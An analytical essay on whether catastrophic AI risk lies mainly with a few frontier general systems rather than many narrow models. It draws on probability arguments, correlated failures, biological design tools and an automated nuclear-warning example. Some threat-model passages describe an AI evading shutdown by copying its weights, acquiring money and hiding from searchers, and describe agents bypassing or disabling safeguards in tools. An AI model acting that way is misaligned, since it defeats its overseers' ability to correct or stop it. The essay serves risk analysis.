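# Does catastrophic AI risk lie with a few frontier general systems?

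## The argument and its terms

Most artificial intelligence in daily use does one job. A bank runs a model that flags suspicious card payments, and a hospital runs another that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A small number of general systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, answer legal questions and help plan experiments. People who worry about AI disasters have mostly focused on these general systems. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses only risks that arise there. This focus often reflects a stronger view that nearly all catastrophic AI risk comes from a few of the most capable general systems, so the number of single-purpose models does not matter to it. This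 report calls this view the concentration claim.

Nobody has a full count of single-purpose models, but two public registers give an idea of the scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. It updated the list on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page, and the software vendor IntuitionLabs counts 1,614 entries in that update. As of that month, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, so nearly all the entries are single-purpose. The list is also an undercount. The FDA warns that it is not comprehensive, and the agency regulates only a subset of the AI in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*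 (2026).

The other register is far larger and much more mixed. Developers share models on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* puts the total at over 3 million. Many of these are altered copies of general models. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, alone has more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). theCUBE Research found that, among models that state a size, those with fewer than a billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) account for 83% of downloads, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. A small model is not always a narrow one, but a model with under a billion parameters is far from the leading systems, which by Bengio and colleagues' estimate cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

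### What the terms cover

A narrow model is built for one task or a small family of tasks. For example, LumineticsCore, a device on the FDA's list, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A general system can do many kinds of intellectual work, including work that nobody specifically trained it for.

General and narrow systems overlap when a developer tunes a general model for one task, for example by training it further on medical scans. In the hospital, the product only reads scans. But a large general model usually keeps most of its other abilities through such training, and someone with access to the model itself could use them. It makes sense to classify a model by what it can do rather than by its current use, so this scan reader counts as a general system. So does a shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general model.

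Biology models are harder to classify. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences. Bengio and colleagues count both as general-purpose because a model trained to predict protein structure can also be used for related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. Yet their glossary describes AI tools for biology and chemistry as specialised models. Both models are narrow under the definition above because their tasks all belong to one family. By contrast, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model, is general-purpose under the EU's AI Act and carries "systemic risk", which the Act uses to mean a risk of large-scale harm. Models have to be classified before the question of harm is considered, because counting every dangerous biology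 model as general would make the claim that narrow models cannot cause a catastrophe true by definition and therefore uninformative.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser. Claude Code, which writes and tests software, is an agent. A chess engine is a borderline case because it chooses its own moves towards a goal but has no tools and no knowledge of anything beyond the board. Agents also make narrow and general systems harder to separate, because an agent can operate a narrow model. It might send a request to a protein-design program, read the result and order the next step in a laboratory. The combination can do far more than the design program alone, which remains narrow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) places laboratory work by AI agents in its "High" risk tier for this reason, arguing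 that the risk grows with the autonomy of the combined system and that no single output needs to be especially sophisticated.

A frontier system is a general system at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether or not it has been released. In July 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put it at the frontier at the time. Because the frontier moves, an open-weight model that matches the best system of a year ago is no longer at the frontier. But anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and run any number of copies. So if some fixed level of ability is dangerous, the danger appears first at the frontier and may later spread beyond it.

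Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. For example, a company might use a model to write training code for the model's successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, uses a stricter definition that covers only systems available to nobody outside the company. The broader definition suits this argument better because a system may do months of work inside the company before it goes on sale. A system that its developer lends to a few private customers counts as externally deployed, even if the public never hears of it.

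A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or lasting loss of human control, though some laws set a much lower threshold. An engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions would qualify. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it varies in severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition in the literature, so they plotted twelve published scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. The least serious cases, "deviations", do some damage and are fairly easy to contain. The most serious, "strict" loss of control, is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The borderline cases fall in between, where the damage is great and containment is costly but possible. If an AI system blacked out a region for a week before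 engineers shut it off, that would be a grave disaster but not a catastrophe. A blackout that lasted until food and water supplies failed across a continent would be a catastrophe.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The number of AI systems in use does not determine how large the risk of catastrophe is.
2. Narrow models on their own cannot cause a catastrophe.
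3. A single, sufficiently capable general system could cause one.
4. Such a system need not be released to do so. Internal deployment could be enough, above all if the system does AI research.
5. Only a few developers have general systems at or near that level.

Therefore nearly all catastrophic AI risk comes from a few frontier general systems, and the number of narrow models does not matter to it.

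The argument depends most on premise 3, which concerns future systems at least as much as present ones. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The premise sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently capable", and people who accept it disagree about how far off that threshold is.

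Under premise 4, a system could do wide harm without being released. A company therefore could not count on averting disaster by keeping a dangerous model to itself, and outsiders could not judge the danger just by looking at the products on sale. Stix and colleagues give reasons to accept this in their report on internal deployment. The most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them. Those companies have a strong incentive to use them for automated AI research, meaning the design, training and testing of further AI systems, because AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable they have. If AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, much of this recursive self-improvement could happen before any release.

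The words "on their own" in premise 2 can mean that no single narrow model could cause a catastrophe, or that all the narrow models in the world could not cause one even in combination. The first, weaker reading leaves room for a disaster in which thousands of trading programs or grid controllers set one another off, in which case the number of narrow models would matter. Only the stronger reading supports premise 1. "On their own" also cannot mean "without a human culprit". Premise 3 allows for a person who uses a general system to build a weapon, so premise 2 must also cover people who use narrow ones. The fair reading is that no number of narrow models, with or without malicious users, could cause a catastrophe unless a general system was involved. That is a bold claim, particularly about protein-design tools.

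A person can accept all five premises and still think that narrow models do harm. A fraud detector can lock people out of their bank accounts, a scan reader can miss tumours, and a credit-scoring model can turn down borrowers for bad reasons. The number of systems matters for harms like these, since more devices reading more scans will make more mistakes. Even for severe harm, Stix and colleagues hold only that small, specialised systems are less likely to be the source in most cases, and they make an exception for models that a company uses to monitor a more powerful AI system. If such a monitor fails, a dangerous general system may run unwatched.

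### Where the argument comes from

The idea that one machine could determine humanity's future is older than almost all of the technology. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful about this, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the thought that human survival depends on building one early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on the danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence, in Brundage's (2015) summary, as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas, and argued that the first one might gain a lead that no rival could overcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares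 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also think that an AI only as capable as a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, coordinate the copies, think faster than people and work without rest, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

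### Two readings of the conclusion

All three of these works are about what one system, or the first of its kind, could do. Even if one system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, it does not follow that most of the risk lies with a few frontier general systems, as the concentration claim holds.

Let *F* be the probability, over some period, of a catastrophe caused by a frontier system, and let *R* be the probability of an AI catastrophe that comes about in any other way. Assume that both probabilities are small and that the two kinds of catastrophe do not overlap. The possibility reading requires only that *F* be large enough to take seriously, while the share reading requires *F*/(*F* + *R*) to be close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 1%. If *R* is 0.01%, the frontier's share is about 99% and the concentration claim holds. If *R* is also 1%, the share is one half and the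 claim fails, although a single frontier system could still cause a catastrophe. A high share also doesn't mean that the total risk is high. If *F* is 0.01% and *R* is 0.0001%, frontier systems still account for about 99% of the risk, but the total is a hundred times smaller than in the first case.

The five premises mostly concern *F* and have little bearing on *R*. Premise 2, if true in its strong form, removes narrow models from *R*. It does not remove general systems that have fallen behind the frontier, including open-weight models that no developer can recall. It also leaves in what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so widely for important decisions that human control erodes without any single system being responsible. The two main rival views challenge the argument at this gap in different ways. On the services view, advanced AI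 need not take the form of one agent at all; on the diffusion view, risk depends on how people use AI. Yudkowsky and Soares depend less on *R* being low. If building a superintelligence makes death nearly certain, and someone is likely to build one, then *F* is so large that the risk from other routes can hardly match it. People who put *F* at a few per cent have to argue separately that *R* is low.

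Some catastrophes would also have joint causes, so shares of the risk can add up to more than 100%. For example, a frontier agent might use a narrow protein-design model to make a pathogen that neither could have produced alone. Removing either system would prevent the disaster, so each is in that sense responsible for all of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%. In such cases, it is clearer to ask how far the risk would fall if frontier systems disappeared and narrow models stayed, and how far it would fall the other way round.

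## Whether the number of models matters to catastrophic risk

Premise 1 holds that the number of AI systems in use does not determine how large the risk of catastrophe is. Simple probability is enough to test it. Number the systems from 1 to *N*, and let *pᵢ* be the probability that system *i* causes a catastrophe within a year. The probability that it causes none is then 1 − *pᵢ*. Suppose the systems are independent, so that a disaster at one makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that no system causes a catastrophe is then the product of all these terms, written Π(1 − *pᵢ*), and the probability *P* that at least one does is what remains:

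*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

As long as the total is small, *P* is very nearly the sum of all the *pᵢ*.

Suppose a million narrow models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and one frontier system has a 1% chance. These figures are invented only to show how the formula works. Together the narrow models have about a 0.1% chance, so the frontier system is ten times as dangerous as all of them combined. The result is very sensitive to the risk per narrow model, as the table shows.

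| Yearly risk per narrow model | Yearly risk from a million of them | Share of the risk from one frontier system at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 10% |

Premise 1 is true as worded. Ten models that each have a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe are as dangerous as a million models that each have a one in a billion chance, so the count alone does not determine the risk. But the concentration claim also includes the idea that the number of narrow models does not matter, which is right only if the risk per narrow model is zero or extremely small. If there are a million narrow models, the frontier system must be about a million times as dangerous as the average one to carry half the risk, and about a hundred million times as dangerous to carry 99%.

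The average risk per model can also mislead. If ten of the million models each carried a risk of one in ten thousand and the rest carried none, the total would again be 0.1%. Adding a hundred thousand harmless models, such as fraud detectors, would not change that total, but adding ten more dangerous ones would double it. The number of narrow models that could cause a catastrophe therefore matters more than the number of models overall.

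### A ceiling on severity

A stronger form of the premise assumes that the harm any narrow model can do, however badly it fails, is capped below the level of a catastrophe. On that assumption, *pᵢ* is exactly zero for every narrow model, rather than just tiny, and the sum over narrow models is zero however many there are.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a catastrophe means ten million deaths and no narrow model can kill more than a thousand people. If each model kills one person per century on average, a million models kill 10,000 people a year and two million kill 20,000. Adding models raises expected deaths proportionally, but the chance that any one of them kills ten million people stays at zero.

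The most harm a narrow model can do depends on how people use it as well as on its capabilities. A device that screens retinas can miss disease only in the patients it examines, so one that examines ten times as many patients can harm ten times as many. Even so, its worst case is easy to describe and has a limit. The limit is much less obvious for some other narrow models, especially protein-design tools.

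A limit is even harder to find for a general system, because its worst case could come from any of the many kinds of work it can do. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance would run out long before harm reached the scale of mass death, so the warning is evidence that the limit is not low, but little evidence of whether harm could reach that scale.

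The ceiling also applies to each model separately, so ten thousand models that each killed a thousand people in the same year would together cause ten million deaths. If the models fail independently, this is practically impossible. Even if one model in 100,000 reached the ceiling every year, that would be about ten of the million models, far fewer than ten thousand.

### One large loss or many small ones

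Whether a huge total comes from one event or many depends on the "tail" of the distribution of losses, the part that covers rare and extreme values. With a thin tail, the probability falls quickly as losses grow. In an exponential distribution, for example, doubling the loss squares the probability of exceeding it. If a loss above $1 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a loss above $2 million has a one-in-a-million chance. With a heavy tail, the probability falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and α sets how fast the tail falls. If α is 1, doubling the loss only halves the probability, so a loss above $2 million has a one-in-two-thousand chance.

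*An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference with an imaginary poll of fifty students. If their heights add up to an unusually large total, many of them are probably a little taller than average. If their Instagram followers add up to about a million, one of them is probably a celebrity. Wierman calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle" and the second the "catastrophe principle".

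The mathematical result behind the second pattern is the principle of a single big jump. It covers a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. If *X*₁ to *Xₙ* are *n* independent losses drawn from the same distribution of this class, then for a very high threshold *t*:

Pr(*X*₁ + … + *Xₙ* > *t*) ≈ *n* · Pr(*X*₁ > *t*)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *t* grows. The right-hand side is almost exactly the chance that one of the losses exceeds *t* by itself. So when the total is very large, a single loss nearly always accounts for most of it.

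If harms from AI are heavy-tailed, the concentration claim gains some support, because a catastrophe would then come from one terrible event rather than a build-up of misread scans. But the chance of disaster still grows in proportion to the number of losses, *n*, so doubling the losses doubles the chance. The principle also leaves open which system the big loss would come from. Answering that requires comparing the tails of different systems.

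*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) proves a version for losses that differ from one another. It gives each loss a constant *cᵢ*, which measures how likely that loss is to pass a very high threshold relative to a reference distribution. The chance that the total passes the threshold is then roughly the reference probability multiplied by the sum of the constants. A narrow model with a firm ceiling on its losses has a constant of zero and adds nothing to this chance. But if the frontier system has a constant of 1, a million narrow models with constants of one in a million would together add as much as the frontier system does. With heavy tails, as in the first formula, the importance of the number of narrow models therefore depends on whether the risk per model is zero or merely small.

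The theorem also has conditions that real harms may not meet. It describes what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but the world's population caps any death toll at about eight billion. In the invented example, a million narrow models with a ceiling of a thousand deaths each could in principle kill a billion people, so the theorem alone cannot rule them out at a threshold of ten million. The theorem also requires the sizes of AI disasters to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and no one has a long enough record to show that they do. The losses must not depend on one another too strongly either. As Foss and Richards point out, the principle fails if two losses are always identical, because then both are large at the same time.

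### Products that fail together

Many AI products share a risk of failure because their makers built them on the same general model. Suppose that a thousand companies each sell a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one product fails and practically no chance that all of them do. If the only possible cause is a flaw in a model that all the products share, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, and all thousand fail at once. Both cases average one failure a year. Counting products therefore overstates the number of separate risks and doesn't show how large each one is.

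Heavy tails can make this much worse. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α equal to 2, a very large total is about a thousand times as likely with a thousand identical losses as with a thousand independent ones.

Model registers show how many models share an ancestor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models then on the Hugging Face Hub. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen were quantizations, which are compressed copies, and five were versions that developers had trained further. A flaw that the IBM model passed on to all its derivatives would be one risk, although the register lists 147 models. Counting families instead of models would still overstate the number of separate risks, because the study treats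 two sizes of the same Qwen model as unrelated. But the study measured similarity from descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, so its results show common ancestry but not that the models fail on the same inputs.

The evidence for large language models is more direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

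Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap may be justified, because some applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what researchers assume independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions they include. Even people who have never met will choose the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting. But a shared error does harm whatever its origin, so for catastrophic risk the cause of the agreement matters less than how much models agree in dangerous situations, and multiple-choice questions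 reveal little about that.

Insurers already distinguish shared failures from isolated ones. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent. It could not absorb a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain, a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. In their research, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even when companies use different providers, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*.

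This evidence only partly supports the concentration claim. Products that run on a general model count as general systems, so if they share a flaw, the risk lies with the underlying model. The risk from thousands of apparently separate products therefore counts as frontier risk if they run on a frontier model. But many of the derivatives on the Hub are built on older open-weight models, and risk from those models lies outside the frontier, which weakens the claim.

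Strictly narrow models can also share weaknesses, for instance because their developers used the same training data or software library. The severity ceiling on each model then no longer fully protects against catastrophe, because ten thousand models that could each cause at most a thousand deaths could together cause ten million.

Frontier systems are not independent of one another. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's agent may also work on similar agents at other companies before any of them can react. Mehta compares this with banking before the 2008 crisis, when regulators checked banks one by one and missed the risks building up across all of them.

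### If nobody can estimate the risks

The probabilities used so far are invented, and some critics doubt that anyone can produce better ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction from AI by extrapolating from past cases, as car insurers do, because no past event resembles it. They also can't calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory connects small AI accidents to large ones. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their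 judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. A high estimate from the first group was at least a hundred times a low estimate from the second.

A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence of skill at judging very rare events, because ordinary forecasts barely test that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

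This objection is even more damaging for narrow models than for frontier systems. In the worked example, the answer depends on whether the risk per narrow model is one in a billion or one in ten million, and we have too little experience to distinguish the two. A year without a catastrophe among a million independent narrow models would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about three in a million per model. It would take three hundred such years to lower that bound to one in a hundred million, the level at which the narrow models' combined risk equals the frontier system's.

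Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They prefer policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so a policy should hold up in that case too. The reply does not show that the estimates are reliable, but it is a good one, because a government that leaves AI development unrestricted is also relying on a judgement about the risk, even if it never puts a number on it.

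If nobody can estimate any *pᵢ*, the share reading of the concentration claim is hard to defend, since it asserts that one unknown quantity is far larger than another. The opposite view, that narrow models add up to a serious share of the risk, is equally hard to defend. The severity ceiling still holds, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how often it fails. An engineer can show that a retina scanner has no way to kill ten million people, and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to do so. The asteroid estimates are credible because they use the same kind of reasoning from a well-understood system, and it works for most narrow models because they do so little.

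For models without a clear ceiling, regulators could rank systems by how much harm they might do. Mehta proposes a score of this kind for AI systems that companies use internally. It multiplies the computing power used in training, the system's autonomy, and its reach into other systems and among users. A frontier system that its developer has sealed off would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models.

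A fraud detector scores close to zero on this measure, and a million of them would add little. A protein-design tool would also score close to zero, because it has almost no autonomy. Mehta designed the score for harm by a system that acts against its developers' intentions, so it doesn't account for a person who uses the tool to make a pathogen and supplies the autonomy the tool lacks.

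## Whether narrow systems can cause a catastrophe on their own

The strong form of premise 2 is that no number of narrow models could cause a catastrophe without a general system being involved, even if malicious people used them. The main reason to believe it is that causing a catastrophe usually takes many kinds of work, and a narrow model can do only one.

### What generality and agency add

An AI system that tried to keep running after its developers decided to shut it down would have to copy its weights to other computers, get the money to pay for them, and hide from the people looking for it. It might also have to persuade people to help. Nobody has written out all the steps, so the system would have to work out the missing ones itself. It would also have to work across domains, since breaking into a network takes different skills from opening a bank account. A general agent could in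 principle do all of this, but a narrow system such as a fraud detector couldn't do any of it.

Agency without generality is not enough for a system to cause a catastrophe on its own. A chess engine plans many moves ahead and recovers from setbacks, but it can do nothing outside the game. A chatbot that can answer questions in every field but takes no actions has the opposite limitation, because a person has to carry out whatever it suggests.

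Being able to recover from obstacles matters greatly in long plans. A task with 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). At 80% per step, the whole plan works about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If an agent notices each failure and retries the step once, its success rate per step rises to 96% and the plan works 44% of the time. With up to two retries per step, the plan works 85% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent and no failure ruins the plan. The second assumption would often be false for a criminal plot, because one failed step can alert the police.

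For loss of control, premise 2 looks sound. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: an AI system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The capabilities include hiding its behaviour from overseers and defeating attempts to regain control. A narrow model may have the opportunity, but it has almost none of the capabilities. Mass death is a harder case for the premise because it doesn't require an AI system to escape control, and a person who wants to kill can supply whatever the model lacks.

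### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre places the most acute danger where three properties meet. The table gives his criteria, with some of his examples.

| Property | A system is strong in it if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | carries out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
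| Generality | handles many tasks beyond its specific training and can learn new ones | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Aguirre wants the law to follow the same pattern. A developer could train a system that was strong in only one property without telling anyone. A system strong in two would need to be registered before training and independently audited before release. A system strong in all three would need a government's approval before training, and its developer would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at fault.

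This account explains why a self-driving car, which acts autonomously and can kill people, doesn't threaten human control. But it assigns tiers by counting a system's strong properties, regardless of what the system is good at. AlphaFold and GPT-4 fall in the same tier because each is strong in just one property, and a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses would too. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier".

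That is a large exception to make in a footnote. The three properties are a good guide to which systems might act against people's wishes, but a poor guide to misuse, where the user provides the autonomy and generality and needs only expertise from the model. Aguirre compares AI tools to a chainsaw and the systems he fears to a pet tiger, to show that a tool can be dangerous without being inherently unsafe. The comparison is fair for most narrow models. But nobody can kill ten million people with a chainsaw, and it is much harder to be sure that the same is true of a few specialised models.

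### Biological design tools

Specialised biological models are the best counterexample to premise 2. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe them in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* as "narrow but highly capable" tools that learn from biological data. Researchers use them to design proteins and vaccines. Some can predict which mutations might help a virus evade the immune system, which helps vaccine developers but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

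The most systematic attempt to rank these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides by Zakaria (2026), describes the method. The researchers searched the scientific literature, asked experts for suggestions and ran a further targeted search. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to automating experiments. They shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities and chose 57 of those for full assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks and types of tool. Each tool's score combined its capabilities for misuse with its maturity and availability.

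RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of 57 tools (23%) in its top group, "Red", which indicates high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up assessment, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source, so their developers can't recall them.

The researchers deliberately chose the 57 tools from among the most capable, so the 23% figure does not apply to biological tools in general. Nobody has assessed the other 1,074 in the same way. A Red score marks a tool as a priority for closer testing, which the slides urgently recommend, but it does not mean that the tool could cause a pandemic. The index still shows that these tools, unlike a retina scanner, have no clear limit on how much harm they could cause.

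The index also dates quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing an observatory to detect and assess new tools. In spring 2026 NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported "steady, incremental progress" across such tools. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes, not just parts, for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. They are harmless to people and far simpler than most human pathogens, so the experiment is weak evidence about pandemics.

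Governments may overlook such tools if they concentrate on the largest AI models. Some reporting rules apply only to models that took a very large amount of computing power to train, because computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, it is an open question whether it is also a good guide for biological tools. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine strategies against AI-enabled bioweapons, including protecting biological tools and datasets directly. The report treats the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

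### Who operates the tool

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a design tool does nothing until a skilled person uses it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that the user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, often write some code, interpret the output and combine the results with those of other tools. The result is a design on a computer, which someone still has to make and test. Few people can do all this, and hardly any of them want to kill millions. Aguirre similarly argues that a rich person could in theory hire a team of chemists to develop chemical weapons, but would struggle to find any willing to do something so plainly illegal and wrong.

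General agents could weaken both barriers, because an agent may have the skill and will do as its user asks unless its safeguards hold. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. This falls far short of designing a weapon, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing the agents' design abilities next. Richard Moulange of CLTR expects people will soon send their biology questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Safeguards inside the tools may not help much, since experiments suggest that an agent can ignore, bypass or disable them, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

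If the danger comes from an agent that operates a design tool, premise 2 still holds as worded, because a general system is involved. But the premise then gives much less support to the concentration claim, which depends on narrow models not mattering, because here the narrow tool makes the agent more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum writes that such risks "emerge from their coordination rather than from any individual component alone". The Forum is an industry body for frontier AI developers, so it has some interest in spreading the responsibility, but its reasoning is sound.

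The defence also leaves out people who need no help, such as the biologists and programmers in a state weapons programme. GovAI argues that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible for such people even if they did nothing to help a beginner. If a narrow tool enabled such a programme to make a catastrophic pathogen it could not otherwise have made, and no general system was involved, premise 2 would be false. There is no public proof that any current tool can do this, but the premise has to cover future tools too, and nothing about being narrow prevents a model from becoming that good at biology.

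Frontier agents could account for most of the risk even if every route to catastrophe also required narrow tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts who use design tools without a general system have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that people who rely on agents to run the same tools have a 0.09% chance. Removing the agents would cut the total risk by 90%, while removing the tools would eliminate it, because both groups need them.

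That result holds only if agents can't replace the tools. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, and that beginners may use agents to build new tools for narrow tasks. If agents could do both well, taking away the existing tools would do little to stop the people who rely on agents, and most of the risk would lie with the general system. Premise 2 would then become closer to true as general systems improved, though the risk from experts would remain.

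Current tests don't settle how dangerous AI tools are in combination. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, whereas a real project might use several AI systems together, so the results could overstate or understate the risk. They also find that safeguards on specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those on general systems.

### Narrow models with great authority

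A narrow model can also be dangerous because of what people connect it to. For example, a model might have the single task of reading satellite data and reporting whether enemy missiles are on their way. If its alarm automatically launched nuclear weapons, one false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Invented numbers show how little room for error there would be. If the model checks the data once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will raise one about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, more than 98% of its alarms will be false, even if it never misses an attack. An officer who caught 99 out of 100 false alarms would prevent nearly all of the mistaken launches, reducing their rate from about one every two years to one every 190.

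Something like this happened in 1983, when a computerized Soviet warning system, which was not AI in the modern sense, mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a few American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. That knowledge of strategy was not in the satellite data. A narrow model has no such knowledge, so its narrowness makes it more dangerous in this position. Models of all kinds can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that make mistakes when the background lighting changes.

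AI can change the probability of a nuclear disaster even if the model's capability adds nothing to the severity. A simple rule that launched missiles whenever a sensor reading passed a fixed level would be just as deadly, which is why one could object that this is really a nuclear risk. But governments are more likely to hand a decision to a model that performs well, and an officer who has seen it make no mistakes for ten years may stop checking it. The AI risk is fairly measured as the chance of disaster with the model in place minus the chance under the arrangement it replaced. A model that was more accurate than the old system, with the same officer overseeing it, could even reduce the risk.

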